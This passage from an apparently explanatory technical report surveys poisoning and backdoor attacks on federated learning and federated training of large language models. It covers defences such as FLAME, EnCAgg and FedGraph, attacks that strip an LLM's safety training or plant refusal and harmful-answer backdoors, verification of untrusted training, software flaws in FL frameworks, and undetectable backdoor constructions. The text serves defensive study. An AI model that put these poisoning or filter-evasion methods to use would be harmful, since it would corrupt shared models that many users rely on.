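Clustering lets the server filter updates without a prior standard for what a good update is. FLAME combines clustering with clipping and noise. The server groups updates that point in similar directions and keeps the largest group, on the assumption that most clients are honest and send similar updates. It then clips these updates, averages them, and adds random noise to weaken any small backdoor that remains. In the round with (−19, 0.5), clustering removes the attacker's update and the result is (1.0, 0.5) plus noise. In the round with the rare-disease hospital, clustering would probably remove the hospital's update too. The noise also reduces the model's accuracy, even when there is no attack.

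The largest group is the wrong one to keep if attackers outnumber honest clients. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, consider attackers who decide afresh each round whether to behave, so the malicious share keeps changing. Their server knows at least two clients that are certainly honest. Each round works as follows:

1. The server reduces every update to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the updates vary most.
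2. It measures the distances between the known honest clients and uses one of the smaller ones as a radius.
3. It links updates that lie within this radius of each other into clusters, and looks for the cluster that contains the known honest clients or lies closest to them.
4. It removes members of that cluster that are more than three radii from every known honest client, so that attackers can't join through a chain of small steps. Updates that belong to no cluster stay for a second look.
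5. A small neural network generates artificial updates around the edge of the honest cluster. When the server clusters again, these can act as stepping stones to honest updates just outside.
6. The server averages the real updates in the final cluster. It ignores the number of examples that clients report, because attackers could inflate it.

The next table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients under the attack of Baruch and colleagues. Plain averaging reached 82.0% without attackers.

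| Method | Up to 10% malicious | Up to 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 37.1 | 16.8 |
| Median | 31.9 | 16.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 36.2 | 16.7 |
| Krum | 73.3 | 17.2 |
| FLTrust | 56.5 | 20.2 |
| EnCAgg | 81.0 | 80.7 |

The 60% column shows how much it helps to know that a few particular clients are honest, since the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all rely on an honest majority. FLTrust doesn't rely on one, but its test misses this attack because the malicious updates stay too close to the direction of the honest ones.

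Because EnCAgg reduces millions of parameters to two numbers, an attacker can try to keep those numbers normal while doing damage in the directions that the server ignores. Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack of this kind. EnCAgg still reached 97.5% accuracy with 10% of clients malicious and 94.7% with 60%, compared with 76.1% for FLTrust, the next best method. Zhang and colleagues don't name the data set, but the accuracy is far above any in their CIFAR-10 results, so these figures don't show that EnCAgg would resist the same attack on a harder task.

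The evidence that EnCAgg protects unusual honest clients is weak. Zhang and colleagues do not describe an uneven split of the data between clients, and in a test on news recommendations, removing the artificial updates lowered the score by only about 0.1 points. In the toy round, if clients 1 and 2 are the known honest ones, the radius is 0.1. The rare-disease hospital is about 1.5 away from them, much too far for artificial updates at the edge of the cluster to reach.

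### Where the clean data come from

GuardFed's server took its clean data from the training set, which is easy in an experiment. In a real federated system, the training data belong to the clients and the server isn't supposed to have them. A group of hospitals could agree to release some records with patients' consent. A keyboard company could use public text or typing from volunteers, but these may not resemble what people write in private messages. If the clean data differ too much from the clients' data, the server will penalise honest clients for training on real data. The server also has to keep its test examples secret.

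Small samples miss rare cases. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000, a random sample of 200 records has an 82% chance of containing no patients with the disease. Synthetic records don't fix this, because GuardFed's generator reproduces the patterns in the real records it starts from.

The operator could ask the rare-disease hospital for suitable test cases, but a dishonest hospital would supply cases that make its own update look good. A second hospital with similar patients would be a better source if there is one. EnCAgg uses trusted clients instead of clean data, which is realistic for a consortium that can inspect a few of its members. Those members would need varied patients, because the server will treat whatever they have in common as normal.

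## Large language models trained by many parties

Researchers tested most of the filters described so far on small image classifiers. Large language models have billions of parameters, and poisoning can make them give dangerous instructions or refuse to discuss a topic, rather than just confuse two categories.

Two kinds of group train large language models together. Institutions that can't pool their private text adapt an existing model, and strangers with suitable machines train a new one over the internet, usually on public data.

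### Three laboratories, one model

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are US national security laboratories whose data can't easily leave the site. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes their prototype, a shared language model called Chandler. Each laboratory trains the model on its own data and shares only its weights (parameters). Meta's Torchtitan library trains the model at each site, and NVIDIA's open-source NVFlare software exchanges and averages the weights. Executives at the three laboratories signed a memorandum of understanding that covers data management and the transfer of weights.

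*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes a system with its server at Sandia. A client program at each laboratory opens an encrypted connection to the server and submits training jobs to the local supercomputer. The team started from Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In a test, it divided about two billion tokens of recent research papers among the three sites and compared federated training with training on all the papers in one place. The 8-billion-parameter model took 28 hours to train in eight federated rounds, compared with 45 hours on the pooled papers and 15 on Sandia's share alone. The federated run of the largest model was still in progress in August 2026.

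The team also considered swarm learning, in which a randomly chosen client does the averaging. It chose a fixed server for the larger models because one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 130 GB and the client machines have limited memory. The choice also affects security, because a fixed server is one machine to protect, whereas in swarm learning every laboratory would sometimes have the power of a server.

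Neither account mentions a check for poisoned weights. The agreement and the laboratories' own security presumably provide most of the protection against poisoning, and comparing the three clients' weights would add little. Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker. A median of three clients' weights can tolerate one attacker, but it would often ignore a laboratory with unusual data. Each laboratory can also subtract its own weights from the average to calculate the mean of the other two laboratories' weights. Sandia's researchers plan further work on keeping the model from memorising the data.

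### Small updates to a large model

Many groups don't exchange the whole model. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, each client leaves an original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 32$, $A$ and $B$ together contain 262,144.

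Each client's change to the model is the product of its $A$ and $B$ matrices, but the server usually averages the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, so comparing these matrices doesn't directly compare the resulting models. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one client sends $A = B = 1$ while another sends $A = B = -1$. Both have made the same change to the model, since both products are 1, but the averages are zero and the change disappears. Clients that start each round from the same matrices are unlikely to differ so much. But limits on the matrices' size have a similar problem, because doubling both matrices quadruples the change to the model.

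### Familiar filters on text

*How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared defences on BERT, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and on GPT-2 Medium, predicting the next word in Shakespeare. Ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and attackers were active from round 10 to round 30.

When 10% of the clients training GPT-2 were malicious, backdoors triggered by rare words exceeded a 90% success rate within 12 rounds under norm clipping, and within 17 rounds when the server added a little noise. Multi-Krum and FLAME held the same attacks to a 0% success rate. Both defenses failed when the attackers used Neurotoxin with whole offensive sentences as triggers, and the success rate reached 70% in under ten rounds. Kim and colleagues attribute this failure to the malicious updates being statistically similar to honest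 ones.

Combining the updates took 3.9 seconds with the simpler defences, 27 with Multi-Krum and 63 with FLAME. Kim and colleagues expect this time to grow exponentially for larger models, but in their formula for FLAME it grows only in proportion to the number of parameters and to the square of the number of clients. Scaling down from GPT-2 Medium's 355 million parameters, the formula gives about three seconds for FLAME to combine LoRA updates of 16.8 million parameters.

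Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *FedGraph* that FLAME did much worse on larger models. They fine-tuned three models of about seven billion parameters with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. One backdoor, which made a Llama 2 model produce negative text about a chosen subject, succeeded 81% of the time under plain averaging and 88% under FLAME.

FLAME keeps the largest group of similar updates. Chen, Xu and colleagues argue that in language model training, high similarity instead suggests an attack, because honest clients have varied text while attackers share a goal and so send unusually similar updates. FedGraph links two clients when the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to all the others. The server clusters clients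 by these numbers and drops those outside the main cluster.

This reduced the negative-text backdoor to 0%. According to the abstract, success rates fell below 10% throughout, but the results include exceptions. Some backdoors that made a Llama 2 model refuse requests still worked 15% and 18% of the time, and one that made it answer harmful requests worked 21% of the time. In a sentiment task, the rates stayed between 29% and 50%, but they were similar without the trigger, so most of those errors probably didn't come from the backdoor.

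FedGraph depends on attackers resembling each other, so it could miss a single attacker, or several who train on different text to look less alike. It might also flag two honest hospitals as accomplices because they use the same report templates.

### Losing the safety training

An attacker can do harm without a trigger. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studied this in instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good answers. Malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with full answers. They could take these pairs from public safety datasets or have another language model write them, so the attack needed little money or skill.

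Ye and colleagues used the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with ten clients, three of them malicious. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the set-up with newer models in *Safe-FedLLM*. Both studies used the same sources of honest and malicious text. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a separate classifier labelled safe.

| Method | Ye and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Tao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B |
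|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attackers | 66.2 | 75.8 |
| Plain averaging, 30% malicious | 26.0 | 14.8 |
| Krum or Multi-Krum | 27.9 | 20.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4 | 11.4 |
| Best other existing filter | 25.4 | 18.5 |
| The study's own best defence | 84.2 | 77.1 |

In the newer study, the safe share fell to 20.8% even when only 20% of clients were malicious. Ye and colleagues' measure of general helpfulness barely changed, so an operator who tested only for helpfulness would have missed the attack.

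The researchers think honest and malicious clients train the model to do nearly the same thing, which is to answer requests directly and in detail. The clients' updates therefore look alike, and in one test Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

The design of the experiments also put the filters at a disadvantage. Only three of the ten clients took part in each round, and at least two of those three would be malicious in about 18% of rounds. No rule that relies on an honest majority can work in those rounds. Krum's guarantee doesn't apply even when only one of the three is malicious. The design probably doesn't fully explain the poor results, because Krum raised the safe share only from 9% to 14% in a federation of 100 clients.

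Ye and colleagues' own defence repairs the finished model instead of trying to find the attackers. After the last round, the server trains the model for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples of safe and helpful answers. The score of 84.2% came from examples written by an outside model. When the damaged model wrote the examples itself, with a reminder about safety, the score was 72.9%. This repair takes little work and is compatible with secure aggregation, since the server needs only the combined model. But the test covered openly harmful behaviour and didn't show that the extra training removes a backdoor with a hidden trigger.

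In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients train on refusals, and the shared model learns to refuse a topic the attacker has chosen. A test that counts refusals as safe could give such a model a good score. Finding the problem would require asking the model harmless questions about that topic.

Tao and colleagues instead train a probe to recognise malicious updates. It takes the changes that LoRA made in the model's first layer as a vector $\tilde x$, scaled to length one, and computes the probability that the client is malicious:

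$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde x + c)$$

The values $a$ and $c$ come from earlier training on labelled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training with the probe took 2 hours 40 minutes, five minutes longer than without it.

The best result, 77.1%, depends on a second "shadow" copy of the LoRA matrices. Each client trains this copy alongside the real one, and the server uses it only for the check. A dishonest client could train the shadow copy on harmless text and then send a poisoned real update. A version that checks the client's final real update avoids this problem and scored 66.0%. Someone who knew the design could still attack it easily by changing later layers, because the probe examines only the first.

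The test conditions also favoured the probe, because its training examples came from the same datasets as the attacks. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may not transfer to another base model and that clients must start from the same random LoRA values as its training examples.

### Poisoned text at honest clients

Institutions that train a model together may be more likely to download bad data by accident than to attack each other. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tested federations in which every client was honest but some had unknowingly collected poisoned examples. The models had seven billion parameters, and the backdoor trigger could be an ordinary word such as "Firstly".

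The backdoor worked more than 70% of the time when 2% of each client's examples were poisoned, and 93% to nearly 100% of the time when 10% were. Krum and FreqFed, a filter based on frequency patterns in the updates, kept the rate near zero while fewer than half the clients had poisoned data. They failed once most clients did, because poisoned updates were then the norm.

Attested training can't prevent this either, since every client runs the right program. The text has to be screened where it is held, but a client may not recognise a pattern from its own examples alone. In *ProtegoFed* (2026), clients send synthetic summaries of their data, and the group combines these to help each client judge its own examples. A dishonest client could still send a misleading summary.

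The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary, centralised data. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, while 100 were not reliably enough. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The backdoor was simple and made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

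If this holds for federated training, adding honest clients won't by itself make a fixed number of bad documents harmless. A rule such as "less than 1% contamination is acceptable" would also be unsafe. In the laboratories' test set of 124,459 examples, 250 would be 0.2%.

The result doesn't show that one client with 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a federated model, because averaging dilutes that client's update and clipping may shrink it. Zhao and colleagues found that an attack's success depended heavily on how many clients held poisoned data. With the proportion of poisoned data held at 10%, the success rate was below 1% when one client in ten was affected and above 60% when four were. They varied shares rather than document counts, so neither study gives the number of documents a federated attack would need.

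A malicious client may need fewer than 250 poisoned documents, because it can multiply its update or change its training objective. The finding is more worrying for honest participants who all draw on the same public text.

### Training over the internet

Ordinary distributed training exchanges gradients after every step. For a model of 72 billion parameters, one set of gradients takes up 144 GB at two bytes per parameter. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take almost three hours per step.

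DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets machines communicate much less often during training. It works much like federated averaging. Each machine trains alone, often for several hundred steps, before sharing an update. DiLoCo's main addition is a second optimiser, which treats the average update, with its sign reversed, as a gradient and carries momentum from round to round.

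*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that also compressed the updates. Participants, called peers, trained for 30 steps per round. From every block of 4,096 values, a peer sent only the 64 largest, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits per block instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The peer carried what it left out into the next round.

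Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication per round, with each node's download speed limited to 500 megabits per second. These figures are hard to reconcile, because one compressed contribution from a model this size is about 2 GB, and downloading 16 of them at that speed would take more than eight minutes. The actual connections were probably faster.

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest collaborative pre-training run over the internet by model size and computing power. The next table compares it with two earlier runs, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per training token.

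| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable hardware |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. So open participation didn't ruin the model, but a backdoor would not show up in the score.

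### Scoring each contribution

Covenant-72B relied on a system called Gauntlet, developed for the Templar training network, to decide which contributions to use. A validator applies a peer's contribution to the current model and measures how much it reduces the loss on a small batch of text $D$:

$$\text{score}_r(D) = L(\theta;\,D) - L(\theta_r';\,D)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model and $\theta_r'$ is the model after peer $r$'s contribution. The validator computes this score twice, once on text it assigned to that peer and once on other text. A peer that trained on its assigned text should improve the model more on that text. If its contribution improves the model more on the other text, the peer gets a negative score, which discourages peers from copying each other's work.

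To save time, the validator tests only some peers in each round, but it keeps a running rating of every peer. It also runs quick checks on all peers, such as whether each is working from the current model. The system scales contributions relative to their median length so that no peer can dominate the average with a very large update.

On average, 24.4 peers submitted work at each step and the system used 16.9 of their contributions, so about 31% went unused. Checking accounts for part of this, but the operators also deliberately kept spare peers in case others dropped out.

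Gauntlet tests whether a contribution is useful but doesn't check whether the peer did the prescribed computation. A peer could train on its assigned text plus some poisoned documents and still reduce the loss. Each peer processes 5,760 text sequences in a round, so 250 poisoned ones would be about 4% of its work. The other contributions would dilute the effect, but a contributing peer has about 6% of the weight, far more than one phone in a Gboard round. The peer can also return in later rounds.

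Each peer needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 processors, which made fake peers expensive. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participant identities and treat this as a minimum number of participants, because an identity can pass to a new owner. But one owner could hold several identities, so the true number could be lower.

The participants also have to trust the validator, because it selects the contributions and could dishonestly favour its accomplices. Recording its choices on a blockchain makes them visible but doesn't show that the scores were correct.

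### Fingerprints of a computation

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 2025 using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. Untrusted machines run by strangers generated the attempts, and separate training machines updated the model. The main concern was that someone running an untrusted machine might save money by using a smaller model, or the right model at lower precision.

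Ong and colleagues introduced the check, TOPLOC, in a 2025 paper of the same name. While the model processes text, its last hidden layer produces thousands of values for each token. For every 32 tokens, the worker encodes some of the largest values in a 258-byte fingerprint. The validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the values, with some tolerance because different processors round differently. This is much faster than generating the text, since the validator can process all the tokens at once. In Ong and colleagues' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm.

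A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A worker could generate an answer with a small model and then run it through the large one to get a valid fingerprint, so INTELLECT-2's validators also checked whether the large model would plausibly have chosen those tokens. A worker could also generate many answers with the large model and submit only the ones it preferred, each with a valid fingerprint. TOPLOC checks text generation and does not check whether the training machines computed their updates correctly.

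### Repeating the work

When the data are public, the most direct check is for someone else to repeat the training. Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, give the same job to at least two providers and call in a referee only if the results differ. The referee doesn't have to repeat the whole job:

1. Each provider commits to hashes of its model at points throughout the run.
2. The referee compares the hashes halfway through. If they match, the disagreement began later; if not, it began earlier. Repeating this finds the first step on which the providers disagree.
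3. The referee searches within that step for the first operation with different results, such as one matrix multiplication.
4. The referee computes that operation itself and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

Verde can find the disputed step in a run of 100,000 steps with about 17 comparisons. This requires honest providers' results to match exactly. Results from different processors normally don't, because rounding makes the answer depend on the order of additions. Verde uses a software library that fixes this order, which slows the computation somewhat. The larger drawback is that every provider does the full job, so the total computation at least doubles even if nobody cheats.

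Verde gives the right result if at least one provider is honest. If a share $p$ of providers is dishonest and they all collude, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen providers are all dishonest is roughly $p^k$. With 20% dishonest, that is 4% for two providers and 0.8% for three. Verde would also accept a correct computation on poisoned text, because every honest provider would get the same poisoned model.

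*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to verify training without repeating the whole run. The trainer saves the model at intervals, along with a record of the data and settings for each step. A verifier repeats a few of the steps, usually those that changed the model most, and accepts the proof if the results are close to the saved ones. The trainer has to store many copies of the model, and the verifier needs the training data. The evidence that this method prevents cheating is weak.

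Honest repetitions of training differ slightly, so the verifier can't demand an exact match, and a forger can exploit this tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) showed how someone with a finished model could invent a training history for it. The forger makes up a series of intermediate models, then alters the training examples slightly until each step appears to lead to the next. This took less computing than real training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues used further attacks to forge proofs that passed under a range of verification settings, and concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theoretical understanding of deep learning.

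Zero-knowledge proofs of training check exact arithmetic, so they avoid this tolerance problem. But producing one for a model with tens of billions of parameters would take far more computing than repeating the training run.

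## Securing the software and deciding on release

Rerunning a training job shows whether a machine ran the agreed program correctly. But if someone altered the program before the participants installed it, every honest machine will produce the same wrong result.

Suppose an intruder changes the training package used by all ten clients in the toy round so that it reverses the sign of the first parameter. Client 1 then sends (−1.0, 0.5) instead of (1.0, 0.5), and the other nine updates change in the same way. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean are all (−1.0, 0.5), and Krum selects an update with the same values. Clipping makes no difference because reversing a sign doesn't change an update's length. Client 10 had to send (−19, 0.5) to produce the same mean alone, but here no client's update differs noticeably from the rest. If the server trained a reference update with the same package,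 it would match the clients' updates, and attestation would correctly show that every client had run the approved program.

### Files and messages that run code

Python programs often save models in the pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and the program that loads the file follows them. Whoever writes the file can add other instructions, so opening a stranger's model can give that stranger control of the computer. HiddenLayer's *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026) describes this flaw in Flair, a language-processing library that loads models with a PyTorch safety restriction switched off. The flaw affected every version from 0.4.1 to the latest available in February 2026.

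Federated servers are especially exposed to this problem because they open objects from many clients in every round. NVIDIA FLARE, the software that connects the three national laboratories, had such a flaw in how it decodes messages. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), an entry in the public register of software flaws, a malicious message might let an attacker with a low-level account run code. That code would run while the software was opening the message, before any check of the update inside.

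GCVE's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the server component of another framework, FedML, but exploiting this one doesn't require an account. FedML's developers did not respond to the person who reported it. More than two weeks after the disclosure, Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting fedml package* (2026) still listed no fixed version.

A third framework, vantage6, used pickle by default until version 4.0.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-23930* (2023). GitLab's *GHSA-x9f6-9rvm-mmrg* (2026) describes a different problem in vantage6, where a malicious algorithm running on a participant's machine could access the input and output files of other algorithms there. A hospital that runs jobs for several research projects could therefore expose one project's data to another.

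### Exposed controls

FLARE also had a flaw in the user management of its web dashboard. Someone without an account could bypass authorisation, and the possible effects include data tampering and running code. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) reports that version 2.7.2 fixed three FLARE flaws in all. On 29 April 2026, the day after publication, the register showed no known exploitation of either flaw described here.

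Attackers have exploited Ray, an open-source program that distributes AI jobs across a cluster of machines. Its job interface accepts work without a password because the developers intended it only for closed networks, but many users connected Ray to the internet. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described a campaign that the company named ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords and data from running AI jobs.

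Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, reported a second campaign, which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to spread to every machine in a cluster, and kept their processor use to about 60% to avoid notice. More than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet by then, though that count includes decoys and servers that nobody had broken into. The attackers mainly wanted computing power. With the same access to a training cluster, someone could have changed the model instead, which would have been easier to hide because changing a few parameters uses almost no processor time.

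Ray's developers dispute that the open interface is a vulnerability and have not patched it. They do now offer optional token authentication, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023).

Keeping Ray off the internet isn't a complete defence either. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) describes a second flaw that lets a malicious web page attack Ray through a developer's browser. The fix came out in November 2025. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, confirmed on 17 August 2026 that attackers were exploiting the flaw, and gave federal agencies until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it.

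| Software and flaw | Published | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| vantage6, unsafe task format | October 2023 | Before 4.0.0 | Version 4.0.0 |
| Ray, open job interface | November 2023 | Disputed | No patch; optional authentication from 2.52.0 |
| Ray, attack through a browser | November 2025 | Before 2.52.0 | Version 2.52.0 |
| FedML, unsafe messages | April 2026 | Up to 0.8.9 | None by 21 April 2026 |
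| FLARE, unsafe messages | April 2026 | Before 2.7.2 | Version 2.7.2 |
| FLARE, dashboard access | April 2026 | Before 2.7.2 | Version 2.7.2 |
| vantage6, access to other jobs' files | June 2026 | Before 5.0.0 | Version 5.0.0 |

### Stolen credentials and altered packages

An attacker who steals the certificate of client 10, a hospital, can send updates in its name. The server will give those updates the same weight as the hospital's own and log them as coming from the hospital. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers searched the machines they had taken over for cloud credentials, so a break-in at one participant can lead to a poisoning attack on the whole group. Revoking the certificate stops further updates but doesn't remove the earlier ones from the model.

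Altered packages can reach every participant at once. PyTorch's announcement *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* describes how somebody uploaded a malicious package to the public Python index under the same name as a component of PyTorch's development version. People who installed that version on Linux during that period could get the malicious package, which collected files and keys from their machines and sent them out. PyTorch renamed the component and reserved the old name. The attacker only stole data, but a package inside the training library could also have changed the training.

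### A review of the software

GovTech recommends most of the ordinary controls against these attacks. Adding a few more gives a review that a small consortium could carry out:

1. **Enrolment.** The operator confirms who each institution is before issuing its certificate, and records who owns the certificate and when it expires. The institution keeps the private key in hardware that won't export it. An approved network address alone isn't enough to identify a client.
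2. **Code.** A controlled build system produces the training software, so that nothing comes from an operator's laptop. The build fixes the version and hash of every dependency, which would block a swapped package. Each client and server checks the signature before running the software.
3. **Loading.** The server accepts updates only in a format that stores plain numbers, such as safetensors. It opens anything else in an isolated container that has no network access, no credentials and no other client's data. It also checks that every value is a finite number, because one invalid value can make the whole average invalid.
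4. **Cluster controls.** Job interfaces and dashboards require authentication even on the internal network, and somebody is responsible for installing security updates within days.
5. **Records.** The operator logs what went into each model version and who took part.
6. **Release.** Clients install a model only if it carries two signatures, one from the training team and one from a reviewer who doesn't answer for the launch date.

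Scanning files for malicious code usefully supplements isolated loading but can't replace it. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes the example of Fickling, a tool that inspects pickle files. Until version 0.1.6 in December 2025, Fickling's list of dangerous modules was incomplete, and it rated some unsafe files "likely safe".

The second signature, the reviewer's, means the operator can't override the reviewer's decision to stop a release, even under pressure. It also helps after a break-in if the reviewer's key is kept off the training cluster, because an intruder who changed the model there could get the first signature but not the second. The signatures show only that the signers approved that exact file, not that the model is good.

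### Records that can identify a client

*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, argues that any response to an attack needs evidence of who acted, what changed and when, in a form others can verify. GovTech recommends that operators record the model version, code version, configuration and participating clients for every run. They should also record when each round started and ended, any dropouts, whether secure aggregation and differential privacy were on, and where they stored the saved models. Including the previous model's hash in each entry would let an investigator trace a release back to the starting model.

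These records can help identify an attacker even when secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Suppose a federation of 100 clients draws ten at random in each round, and later tests show that the model suddenly got worse in four particular rounds. An honest client has a one in 10,000 chance of having taken part in all four. With 99 honest clients, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them took part in all four, so a client that did is very probably responsible. The method needs a saved model from every round and works best if a single client caused all the damage. It can't identify the attacker among ten hospitals that all take part in every round.

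A compromised server could falsify the log. Each client can keep its own signed copy of the hashes of the model it received and the update it sent, so the participants can compare their copies with the server's log.

### Release tests

A regression test compares the new model with the last release on the same inputs. It should list the answers that changed as well as the total scores, because a serious fault may not show in the totals. For example, if both models get 95% of 10,000 scans right, the new one may still have lost 60 correct answers and gained 60 others, and most of the lost answers may come from one hospital's patients.

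Rare cases need their own test set. In a general test set of 10,000 patients, about ten will have a disease that affects one in 1,000. If the number diagnosed correctly falls from nine to seven, the change could easily be chance, and even a fall to zero would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Backdoor tests try particular triggers and count how often the model responds. If a trigger fails in all of $n$ attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below

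$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a trigger fails in all 300 tests, the upper limit on its success rate is about 1%. That result applies only to the trigger tested, and a language with 50,000 words has 2.5 billion two-word triggers. A sensible test set therefore concentrates on known kinds of attack. Tests for image models include added patches and rare objects such as the Southwest planes. Tests for language models include odd words or phrases placed before ordinary requests, dangerous requests that the model should refuse, and harmless questions on sensitive topics that it should answer. Clients can run further tests on private data and vote on the result, as in BaFFLe.

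### Backdoors that nobody can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors would escape any practical test. Their first construction works on any classifier $h$ and uses a digital signature scheme. The attacker keeps the signing key and builds the matching verification key into the model:

$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

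To use the backdoor, the attacker hides a signature in insignificant details of the input, such as tiny changes in pixel brightness. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which its output differs from the clean model's. The proof assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, and every signed software update relies on the same assumption.

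Someone who can read the network's parameters might notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction hides the backdoor from them too, but it applies to a much simpler kind of model. This model turns an input into many random features and trains only the weights that combine them:

$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

Here $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ multiplies the input by a list of random numbers $g_i$ and adds up the results, and $b_i$ is a random shift. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret pattern $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then moves every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

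$$\phi_i(x+s) \approx -\phi_i(x)$$

All the features change sign, so a yes-or-no classifier gives the opposite answer. To anyone who doesn't know $s$, the numbers $g_i$ look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart from random numbers would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, because a fast solution would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) for which researchers have found no fast solution in decades of work.

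Goldwasser and colleagues showed how an attacker can efficiently produce a network that is difficult to check for backdoors. This goes further than Wang and colleagues' result that finding backdoors is NP-hard, which means only that some such networks exist.

The proof that inspection can fail doesn't cover deep networks in which every layer is trained, which most of the experiments described so far used. The attacker also needs to choose the model's random starting values. An ordinary federated client can't do this, but a dishonest server or a supplier of training software or a ready-made base model could. A consortium that trains from scratch could take its starting values from a public random source and let every member check them, but one that starts from somebody else's language model has to trust the supplier.

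The theorem is about detecting backdoors and doesn't prove that nobody can remove them. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a partial defence in which the user adds random noise to each input before running the model.

### Staged release and rollback

Tests can miss a backdoor, so an operator also needs to limit how many people receive a bad model and be able to withdraw it. A staged release starts with perhaps 1% of devices and grows if nothing goes wrong. The operator should decide in advance what counts as going wrong, such as a given rise in corrected words or in complaints from one group of users. Like the Gboard trials described earlier, a staged release can miss a backdoor, and the attacker can wait to use the backdoor until everyone has the model.

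Rollback means returning to an earlier model. The operator has to keep signed copies of past releases and rehearse the switch. Clients should refuse an older model unless it comes with a signed rollback order, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall a version with a known backdoor.

Withdrawing the latest release may not be enough. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the server doesn't know in which round an attack began, so an earlier model may be poisoned too.

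### Removing a client's influence

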